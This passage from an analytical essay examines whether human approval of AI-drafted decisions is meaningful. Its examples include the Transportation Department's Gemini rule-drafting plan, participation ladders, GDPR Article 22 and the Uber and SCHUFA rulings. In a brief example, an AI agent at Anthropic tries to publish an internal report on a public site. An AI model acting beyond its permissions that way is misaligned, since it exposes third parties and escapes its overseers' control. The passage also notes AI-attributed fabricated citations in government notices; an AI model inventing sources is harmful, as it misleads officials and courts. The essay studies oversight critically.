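Government rules are a harder test of Moynihan's argument, because they bind everybody and come from unelected officials. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with its version of Google's Gemini AI model. The department's rules are meant to prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff the month before, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, according to one person who attended. Another employee understood that the staff's job would be "to proofread this machine product".

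Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to turn an idea for a rule into a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. He said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he told colleagues that he wanted rules that were "good enough" and that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one.

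The plan has a democratic basis. Zerzan said that President Trump was "very excited" about it, and voters who object can vote against the president's party. Officials would still have to approve each rule. Elected politicians and their appointees have always signed texts that others wrote, so a defender could say that only the drafter has changed.

But human drafters also help connect voters to rules. Their superiors appoint them, can ask why a clause is there, and can hold them to the answer. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that the department hopes to hand to AI. If Gemini writes most of a rule and the staff correct its wording, the official who signs it may find that nobody chose a particular clause or can explain it, and then she cannot properly answer for it to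 voters. She keeps her formal authority, but much of the real authority has passed to a process that voters cannot question. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

How far this has gone is uncertain. ProPublica relied on department records and six employees, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent was a presenter's forecast. In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it "a marketing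 thing".

The loss of staff may matter more than how much of the text Gemini writes. Since Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. As staff leave, an official who wants to reject a machine's draft has worse alternatives.

Walinsky's question also applies here. People who live beside a pipeline are a tiny part of the national electorate, so elections alone will seldom make their safety decisive. They can also comment on proposed rules, which federal agencies generally publish for comment. On the ladder this is consultation, since the agency decides what to do with the comments. Faster drafting could weaken even this consultation. Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone", and residents with jobs cannot read ten times as many proposals just because the department can write them, while a pipeline company can hire more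 lawyers. Agencies also already use AI to sort public comments, so a machine could draft a rule and then sort the objections to it before an official signs.

A lawsuit can make up for some of this, at least for people who can bring one. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. In a case about grants rather than rules, a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, paused a decision by the health department to fund only abstinence-based programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The department's notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, and Cooper called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies on Teen Pregnancy* presents this as AI use, but the judge was inferring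 from the errors. The department issued the notices, whoever or whatever wrote them. The citation errors had little effect on its officials, while the decision had already led to cuts of millions of dollars in grants. The order temporarily restrained the department, but it did not give the programmes or the teenagers they serve any part in the next decision.

### The employee and the moral crumple zone

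An employee who clears a queue of AI proposals has no electoral mandate. Her employer assigns the queue, sets her pace and can dismiss her, but her name is on the approval if something goes wrong. She may protect customers when she refuses a bad proposal, although she does so within limits that the customers did not set.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system's reputation, even though the operator had little control over its behavior.

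One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the plant sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them. They had made mistakes, but they were relying on an instrument that somebody else had designed and that did not measure whether the valve was closed. Someone who approves an AI agent's action from a one-line summary can be in the same position if the summary describes what the agent intends but not what the command will do.

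How much control an approver had depends on whether she could realistically have refused. Someone who had the whole file and an hour to read it, but signed without looking, did have control. The case for saying so is much weaker if her employer allowed her fifteen seconds a case and would have marked her down for sending too many back. Her right to refuse then makes her responsible on paper, but it is too risky for her to use. Even if she is excused, somebody must hold the people who set the pace and configured the system to account. Otherwise, the claimant who lost her benefit has nobody to complain to.

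Staff can also end up with the blame when they take part in an employer's plans for AI. For *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. The interviewees were most concerned about whether they would keep editorial control, whether it would remain clear who was responsible, and whether the newsroom would recognise their participation as work. Efficiency mattered less to them. The paper contrasts involvement that supports editorial judgement with involvement that merely shifts responsibility onto people who are already short of time.

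They also describe a "participatory ceiling". Journalists may be able to comment on a tool's interface, but outside companies choose its training data and objectives and decide when to update it. A journalist who approves a machine-written summary is answerable to readers for a system that neither she nor her editor can change. Ten interviews in one newsroom cannot show how common this is. But the structure is familiar from other workplaces where an employer buys the AI system and neither a union nor a works council has a say in how staff must use it.

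Arnstein described a harsher version in the 1960s, when some mayors boasted in private that they hired militant Black leaders to muzzle them and destroy their credibility in their own community. She also took seriously the argument that community control could be a trap if it put have-nots in charge of a programme without enough money to succeed. In both cases the have-nots would take the blame for results that the powerholders had largely determined. A higher rung on the ladder can therefore leave people worse off if it gives them more responsibility without more resources.

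### The user and the people she does not ask

A user who approves an agent's action on her own computer has a better claim than an official or employee to be exercising her own power. She was not appointed to protect the provider, and she can stop using the product. If she lets the agent delete her holiday photographs, she has made a bad decision about her own property.

Many actions also affect people other than the user who approves them. The agent at Anthropic that tried to publish an internal report on a public site could have harmed anyone whose information was in it. If a user had approved the upload, she would have accepted that risk on their behalf, and they could not have dismissed her or withdrawn the permission. She would be a powerholder in relation to them, even though she may have no more control over the provider than they do.

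*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* has a term for such people. A secondary stakeholder influences AI systems and is affected by them but has only an indirect relationship with them. The paper's examples include people whose online writing becomes training data. Its ladder rises from informedness to consent to agency, and each rung requires the ones below it, because uninformed consent is not true consent. The user of an agent may have reached consent while the people named in her files have not reached informedness, because nobody has told them that an agent is reading about them.

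Asking everyone affected by an AI agent's action would be impractical in most cases, and a user should not need her correspondents' permission to sort her inbox. But her own approval becomes less adequate as the consequences for others grow. If an agent can publish files or move a client's money, the user's click shows that she agrees, but someone else must have authorised her to agree for the client.

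### Panels and the people who choose them

Seats on an approval panel are not enough to give the affected public power over a decision, even though the panel's members will live with what they approve. Arnstein explains why in her account of placation. The hand-picked "worthy" poor, as she called them, were easy to outvote when they were a minority on a board and had no constituency behind them.

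The "worthy" board member resembles the employee in the moral crumple zone. The party whose proposals they judge chose them both, and both are useful to it whatever they think. The board member lends a decision legitimacy when the board makes it, and the employee takes the blame after it fails. An AI company or agency could get both benefits from a panel of claimants that it selects itself, by advertising the panel's approval at the launch and pointing out after a scandal that claimants had agreed.

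A panel can also begin with a real transfer of power. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the only one of about fifteen cities with significant power-sharing in the Model Cities programme where residents did not have to force city hall to share control. Arnstein says in a note that the city first spent several months of its planning money on organising the community. City staff then helped residents draft an ordinance, which the council passed unanimously. It created a board of sixteen elected residents and eight appointed representatives of public and private agencies. The board could hire and fire the programme's staff, approve its plans and review all its budgets and contracts, though plans also needed the support of a majority of residents in a referendum and final approval from the council.

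The residents' two-thirds majority on the board probably mattered less than who elected them and who worked for them. Neighbours who disliked a member's vote could elect someone else, so she had a reason to resist the agencies. The planners who explained proposals to the board also worked for it. A panel that reviews an AI system's benefit decisions would need similar arrangements, such as technical staff it can dismiss and members the agency can't dismiss.

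### Fung's three dimensions

The official and the hand-picked panel are hard to compare on a single ladder because the official has full authority to decide but does not belong to the affected public, while the panel's members belong to it but decide nothing. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), by the political scientist Archon Fung, treats authority and membership separately by describing any arrangement for public decisions along three dimensions.

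The first dimension is who takes part, which ranges from expert administrators at the exclusive end, through elected representatives and randomly selected citizens, to anyone who wants to join. The second is how participants communicate and decide. They may only listen, or they may state preferences, bargain, or deliberate before reaching a view. The third is how much authority they have over the result, from none, to advice, to joint or direct control.

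Arnstein's ladder mostly measures authority. She could take it as settled who participates because her subject was the have-nots, but that question is unsettled when the approver might be a civil servant or a customer. In Fung's scheme, public comment on a transport rule is open to everyone but carries little authority, while an official's signature on the same rule carries great authority and involves almost nobody. The second dimension of his scheme separates the show of hands in New Haven from the negotiations in Philadelphia.

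Fung also objected that the ladder treats more power for citizens as always better, when consultation may be the right arrangement in some settings. Benefit decisions support this objection. Few claimants would want a panel of neighbours to read their medical records and vote on their claims, even though this would put citizens in control. A panel is better suited to setting general rules, such as what evidence the system may use and which errors are tolerable. In their own cases, claimants need the right to see the draft, correct it and challenge the result.

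His third dimension is still too coarse for the study of approval. "Joint control" could mean a veto, a right to amend or a right to initiate, and these differ greatly when the fallback is bad. None of the dimensions records who can dismiss the participants or end their funding, which decided the matter in Philadelphia. Sorrentino and colleagues make a similar correction for workplaces by replacing the ladder with a grid. It measures depth, or how much influence people have, and scope, which runs from a person's own use of a tool to the policies of the organisation and beyond. A journalist might have complete freedom over how she uses an AI system at her desk but no say over the contract with its maker.

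### The public's part in AI companies' decisions

AI companies have also held participation exercises, mostly about how to design systems rather than whether to approve what those systems do. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed twelve people, nine of whom worked at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that the industry's piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, generally experts rather than members of the public.

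One interviewee, at a large company, recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said such work could end in the claim that the company had talked to some Black people and they had said it was fine. The participants' position is very close to that of Arnstein's "worthy" board members, except that the board members had a vote.

Groves and colleagues sort the methods their interviewees named into the ladder's three bands. They put surveys and requests for comment under nonparticipation, co-design and consultation under tokenism, and citizens' juries under citizen power. Arnstein put surveys one band higher, with consultation. A larger problem with this sorting is that the same method can give participants more or less power. Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, on a citizens' jury about algorithmic decisions,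 and Meta worked with the Behavioural Insights Team on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation. Both let members of the public deliberate, which puts them high on Fung's second dimension. But if the company may ignore the verdict, even a jury that deliberates well is placation by Arnstein's definition.

The interviews are several years old. Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, published *Collective Constitutional AI*, for which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles that an AI system should follow and could add their own. Participants had something like a right to initiate, which is unusual, and Anthropic trained a model on their answers, which changed how it behaved. But the company's researchers turned the statements into training principles, and the company still decided what its products would do.

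Proposals for a "right to AI" respond to this gap. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should help set the objectives and acceptable risks of AI systems, and they distinguish this from narrower rights to an explanation or to contest a decision. Their ladder has four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey, and in the second, companies take limited feedback into structures they own. In the third, government agencies take the central role, and Moynihan would have been content to stop roughly there. Mushkani and colleagues want to go further, with local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together. These are recommendations, and such a council would have only the powers that a law or contract gave it.

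A project in Montreal went beyond recommendations. For his thesis on AI in city planning, Mushkani worked for two years with 30 community organisations on a system that generates images of public spaces. The communities supplied 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, and participants compared pairs of images to train the model. When residents later compared its images with the original model's, they preferred the new images 700 times and the original ones 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. In the terms of *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, this is some agency, because participants shaped the outcome of their own participation. However, they influenced a tool that generates images, and a city can still build something different from what the images show.

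None of these exercises let the public make a decision that bound the organisation in charge. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, observes that consultation results are commonly advisory and proposes a remedy closer to a veto. An organisation would keep a public record linking each contribution to the changes it caused, with tests that anyone could repeat after an update. It would also issue "capability vouchers" that would let authorised community stewards restrict or pause a particular function of an AI system.

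A steward with such a voucher could stop a benefits system from drafting refusals until it had passed a test that claimants helped to write. This would give the steward real power over the proposer, and unlike the official's power, it would not depend on catching each bad draft. But Mushkani derived the design from the documents of four projects and has not tried it in a working agency. The vouchers would apply only within a boundary that the adopting organisation accepts, through its own policy or a purchasing contract. The organisation could withdraw them the first time a steward used one, unless a law or an outside funder required it to keep them.

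## How do laws and courts tell real human involvement from a token gesture?

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate the organisation that decides, and they treat human involvement as a safeguard for the person the decision is about. The best-known rule, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators and judges have therefore had to work out how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated.

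### What an approver is worth to an organisation

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) interpret Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains. The ban covers denials of housing or child benefit, and can cover refusals of a loan or a job. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then tell the person that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

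An organisation whose decisions are not solely automated has none of these duties, though the guidelines call it good practice to inform people anyway, and the GDPR's general rights, such as seeing and correcting one's data, still apply. The exemption gives an agency a legal reason to add an approver even if she never improves a decision. If nobody examines what she does, a claimant could be worse off with an approver who signs everything than with no approver, because an agency that openly automated the decision would have owed the claimant an explanation and, in many cases, a human review on request.

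In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating certain drivers' accounts without human intervention and for failing to inform drivers properly. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated in the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

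Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority found that there was no reviewer, so even if the fine is upheld, the case will not settle how much a reviewer must do.

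### Authority, competence and influence on the result

The Article 29 Working Party foresaw that organisations might fabricate human involvement, and wrote that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. Organisations should also record how much a human takes part and at what stage.

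These conditions exclude an approver who has no right to refuse or who cannot understand the case. It is less clear whether they exclude one who could refuse but hardly ever does, because "actual influence" might mean that she sometimes changes a result, or that she would change one if she saw a reason to. Under the first reading, Carl has actual influence because he refused 30 drafts, even though he refused almost none of the harmful ones, and an official who correctly accepted 1,000 sound drafts has none.

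The guidelines also allow for cases where volume makes routine human involvement impractical, such as an employer who receives tens of thousands of job applications and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. This is a sensible concession, since human review of that many applications would be a formality. A busy organisation can automate openly, if one of the exceptions applies, and accept the duties that follow, or it can pay for enough reviewers to do the work. The guidelines are meant to stop it from taking the cheapest course, which is to hire too few reviewers and call the result human review.

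In March 2025, the Dutch authority began a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land, the draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted. A duty to overrule is stronger than a right to do so, but somebody must still check whether reviewers fulfil it. The people affected do not always know to ask. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

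### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same team of Uber reviewers. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to see the information behind the decisions. The GDPR gives people a right to more information when a decision is solely automated, so the outcome depended partly on what Uber's staff had done.

Uber explained that its software only detected possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq. On paper, the procedure protects drivers well because either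 employee can prevent a deactivation by disagreeing.

In its ruling of 4 April 2023 on the Uber drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its human review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case. Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated every case manually. But nobody had been in personal contact with the drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then used that conversation to decide whether to deactivate the account permanently.

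The same entry also states that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its account of the court's reasoning. Other summaries support the finding against Uber. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected the company's "human in the loop" defence, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers.

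The district court had relied on a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to somebody. The missing conversations matter because the data may not explain why a driver did something. Suppose the software suspects a driver of taking a detour to inflate the fare, when the driver was avoiding a closed road. A reviewer who sees only the trip data may never find that out, however carefully she studies it. Two reviewers with the same data may make the same mistake.

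The appeal court was also right to expect the proof from Uber, which had the case files, because the drivers could not see what anyone in Kraków had done. The ruling therefore establishes only that Uber failed to show that its reviewers had thought about the cases, not that they never did. The figures the court found missing would have helped Uber, perhaps more than they should. Like Carl with his 30 refusals, a company could point to 30 accounts that its reviewers had saved without showing that they had saved the right ones.

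On the same day, the court ruled on Uber's other automated systems and on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers had requested information including their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court treated several such scores and allocations as automated decisions. Across the three cases, it largely granted the drivers' requests for information, according to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

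Scores and ride allocations can reduce a driver's income a little every day without anyone proposing to dismiss her, so there may be no single decision for an approver to sign. In a later class action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay for each ride, and choosing who gets the ride, without human intervention. No company could have a person consider each of those decisions in the time a passenger is willing to wait.

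The drivers who won in April 2023 gained the right to be told, the first of an approver's rights. The court ordered Uber to give them access to the data behind the deactivations so that they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. The case was about information, so winning it did not reopen their accounts. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the access order, and €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

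### SCHUFA and decisions that follow a score

The reviewers in Kraków worked for the company whose software had flagged the drivers. In other cases, one organisation calculates a score and another decides what to do with it, and each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the bureau about her score, it gave her only a general outline of its method, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

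The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score, as Baum and Laux note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles humans play in AI systems. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap. The bureau would owe the woman no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

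This test is easier to apply than the one in Amsterdam, because a court can compare scores with the bank's decisions over many cases instead of establishing how carefully a particular loan officer thought. But a close match could mean either that the bank follows the score blindly or that its staff examine each application and find the score nearly always right. Under the ruling, both banks would draw strongly on the score. Treating them alike is more acceptable than it sounds, because the ruling does not forbid the use of good scores. It brings the scoring under Article 22, which gives the borrower rights to an explanation and often to contest the result. She may need these rights even if the score is right about most other people.

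The court set no percentage for "drawing strongly", but the Polish job centres would probably count, because caseworkers there so rarely changed the computer's profile. Some caseworkers, however, had steered the profile through the answers they entered, and a comparison of profiles with outcomes would miss their involvement.

### Britain, Brussels and two American states

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act contains both the regulators' objection to token gestures and something close to the SCHUFA test. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation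 instead of applying it routinely. Ministers can now specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Act also loosens the rule itself by letting British organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations that can lawfully automate a decision have less reason to appoint a token approver, but also less reason to pay for meaningful human review.

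In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, according to PPC Land. The text would also clarify that an organisation may decide by automation alone even where a human could have made the decision. As of August 2026, it was still a proposal.

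Some American states have made human review of health insurance decisions stricter. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that judgement, after considering the recommendation of the patient's provider and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

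Both laws focus on decisions that go against the patient. Software may still recommend or grant treatment, but a person must take responsibility for refusing it. This gives the patient a better fallback than most approval rights do. If the Arizona medical director withholds her signature, the insurer cannot deny the claim on medical grounds, although the patient may have to wait.

It is harder to find out whether a director has exercised independent judgement. Knight describes large health plans where an AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers study the most complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a timestamp. If a patient later challenges a denial, most plans can show that somebody looked at it, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation the reviewer saw. The article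 comes from a health-care vendor with an interest in plans buying better systems, but its point about evidence is sound, because nobody can judge a reviewer's decision without knowing what information she had.

### Gates and switches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used for benefits, credit and employment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

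The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. This part of the Commission's package has become law, unlike the proposed change to Article 22.

The Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, so McClune (2026) goes too far in *AI's human in the loop means you* when she complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply. Her complaint that nobody says who the human is is stronger, because the company makes the appointment. She describes firms that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and now employ them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Such a contractor may be more than competent, but the client can easily dismiss her again if she stops the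 system too often.

Baum and Laux classify human roles by what would happen if the human did nothing. If no decision could take effect without her, she is a "gate" and part of the decision process. If decisions would take effect anyway but she can prevent or change them, she is a "switch" and stands outside the process. They argue that oversight belongs to the second role, so requiring a person's approval for every decision does not by itself make her an overseer. An overseer must also be systematically prepared, able to monitor the system consciously, and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A person who approves everything unread is a gate and meets none of these requirements.

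They apply this to the two European rules. The wording of Article 22 excludes only decisions made without a human, so a perfunctory approval step could satisfy it, while Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A trained overseer who does not approve each decision may therefore protect people better than an approver who does. The contrast is weaker in practice, because regulators and the Amsterdam appeal court had already interpreted Article 22 as requiring more than a human's presence.

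One could also object that a gate can be a form of oversight. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux do not claim to explain the Act's terms, but this provision suggests that its drafters saw no conflict between gating a decision and overseeing it. A gate also has an advantage for the person affected. If an overworked reviewer never gets to a driver's file, the driver keeps working under a gate but would be left without an account under a switch.

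Their argument is more persuasive about people who hold both roles. An approver acting as a gate has to keep the work moving while everyone waits for her, but as an overseer she also has to ask whether the work should go on at all. They suggest that someone independent and more senior look for patterns across many decisions, and that the approver's software show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The first measure would help catch a fault that recurs in forty drafts but is easy to miss when reviewing them one at a time.

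They also consider where the human's judgement comes from. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score may weigh it against her own legal reasoning. But a hospital clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for years may have learned to recognise danger the way the system does, and will then judge that way even when she overrides an alert. Experience with the system makes her more competent in one sense but less independent of it. A legal test based on training and years of service would not distinguish her judgement from an independent one.

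### Authority, competence, information, time and results

The rules and rulings overlap a good deal, although none covers everything.

| Condition | Where it appears | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Article 29 Working Party; AI Act | The employer may punish people who use it |
| Competence | Article 29 Working Party; AI Act; California; Arizona | A skilled reviewer may still defer to the machine |
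| Information | Article 29 Working Party; California | The information may all come from the system under review |
| Time | No minimum in any of them | The reviewer may be unable to use her authority, skill or information |
| Effect on results | Amsterdam appeal ruling; SCHUFA ruling | Changes may be mistaken, and agreement may be justified |

Time would be the easiest of these to check. An official who approves 1,000 drafts in a 37.5-hour week has two and a quarter minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can have read at most 112 of them. Her working hours alone would refute a claim that she had considered all the relevant data in every case, without any inquiry into her state of mind. The words "individually" in Arizona and "effectively" in the AI Act arguably already imply enough time, but a court would have to decide how much is enough, probably after the harm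 had occurred.

The effect of human review on results is harder to interpret, because neither European court asked how many wrong decisions the humans had corrected. The experiments with planted commands show that an organisation can measure this, but none of these rules requires it to. A company may therefore meet a legal standard of human review without knowing whether its reviewers catch any errors.

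### The claimant under a perfect reviewer

An agency can pass all five of these tests without giving the claimant any power, because they all concern the relationship between the reviewer and the machine. Suppose the agency's official has the authority to change any draft, knows the law, sees the whole file, has an hour to read it and often corrects the machine. The claimant is much safer than she would be with Carl, but she still has no say over who the official is or what rules the official applies.

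The laws give affected people some rights, but most of these belong on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Under the AI Act, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, which is informing. The GDPR requires an organisation that assesses the risks of its data processing to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which is consultation. Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention and lets them contest the decision. A claimant may win, but she has to persuade someone appointed by the organisation that made the decision.

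Explicit consent comes closest to giving the affected person a right of approval. An organisation that relies on this exception cannot decide her case automatically unless she agrees. She can veto the method but not the decision, and how much the veto helps her depends on the alternative. A borrower who can choose a human loan officer instead loses little by refusing, but one who would have to wait two months may feel she has no choice. The organisation does not need her consent if a contract or a law gives it another exception. German works councils have stronger, collective rights over technology at work, but these come from labour law, not from any test of human review.

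By organising and getting outside help, Uber drivers achieved what a single driver probably could not have. According to PPC Land, 171 French drivers took their case to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, whose complaint led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, €290 million in 2024 and almost €825 million in 2026. Uber is contesting all three. Neighbourhood groups in Philadelphia also organised with outside help in 1967, but they used their position to negotiate a share in later decisions. The drivers' complaint led to fines, which do not go to the drivers, and a finding that a human should have looked at each deactivation first. Uber can comply by assigning more of its own employees to check deactivations, under rules that it writes itself.

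## What does a say without power do for the people who have it?

Most of the rights that data protection law gives to claimants and drivers fall on the token rungs of Arnstein's ladder. But an organisation that is free to ignore advice may still follow some of it, and people may value being heard even when it changes nothing. Researchers have studied both possibilities, mostly in town halls, villages and psychology laboratories rather than in offices where people approve AI decisions.

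### What Spanish towns did with residents' proposals

In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) traced what became of proposals that residents made between 2007 and 2011 through 39 participatory processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The processes included participatory budgets, strategic plans and citizens' advisory councils. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process, such as a walking trail from a castle or a business incubator for small local firms. They used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what the town had done about each proposal three to seven years after the process. If officials formally accepted a proposal but took no action, the researchers counted it as not implemented.

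Of more than 550 proposals with reliable information, the towns carried out 36 per cent in full. They rejected or abandoned about 32 per cent, and carried out a similar share only in part or in a changed form, for instance by building something in a different area than residents had suggested. In 36 of the 39 processes, the town carried out at least one proposal in full. The town kept the right to decide in most of the 39 processes, which makes those processes placation at best, so officials can carry out residents' proposals even when residents have weak formal rights.

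Officials were selective, however. Font and colleagues estimated how likely a town was to carry out different kinds of proposal in full, holding the other features they measured constant:

| Feature | Chance with the feature | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| High cost, compared with low cost | 24% | 49% |
| Challenges the town's existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Money available from outside the town | 49% | 31% |
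| Full support from both politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

The quality of the process made a difference to the chance, which was 45 per cent where the town had paid for facilitators, outside consultants and good information, and 24 per cent where it had provided none of these. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference.

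The 17 per cent comes closest to measuring what residents can get from officials who don't already agree with them. Font and colleagues read it as the rate at which towns act against their own expressed interests, but it probably overstates that rate, because the group includes proposals that either the politicians or the civil servants fully supported. The measure of support relies heavily on interviews held years later, and an official may remember liking a proposal that turned out well. The researchers suspect that their results make the towns look better than they are, since badly run processes often left no documents to study and council staff were important informants.

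They also think that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation. An adoption rate therefore has much the same weakness as an approver's refusal rate. A town that carries out 36 per cent of residents' proposals may have given them much influence or none, depending on what it would have done anyway.

### Speaking before a decision and after it

People can value a hearing that has no effect on the decision. In their 1990 experiment *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a goal for a task. Some students could give their views before the experimenter settled the goal. Others could give them only afterwards, when nothing they said would change it, and the rest were not heard at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it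 fairer than those who never spoke did.

The students who spoke afterwards knew that what they said would have no influence. Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, had already offered the explanation that people take a hearing as a sign that a group respects them as members. On this account, if an official hears a claimant out before refusing her, she may feel that the agency regards her as a citizen, and she may care about that as well as the money.

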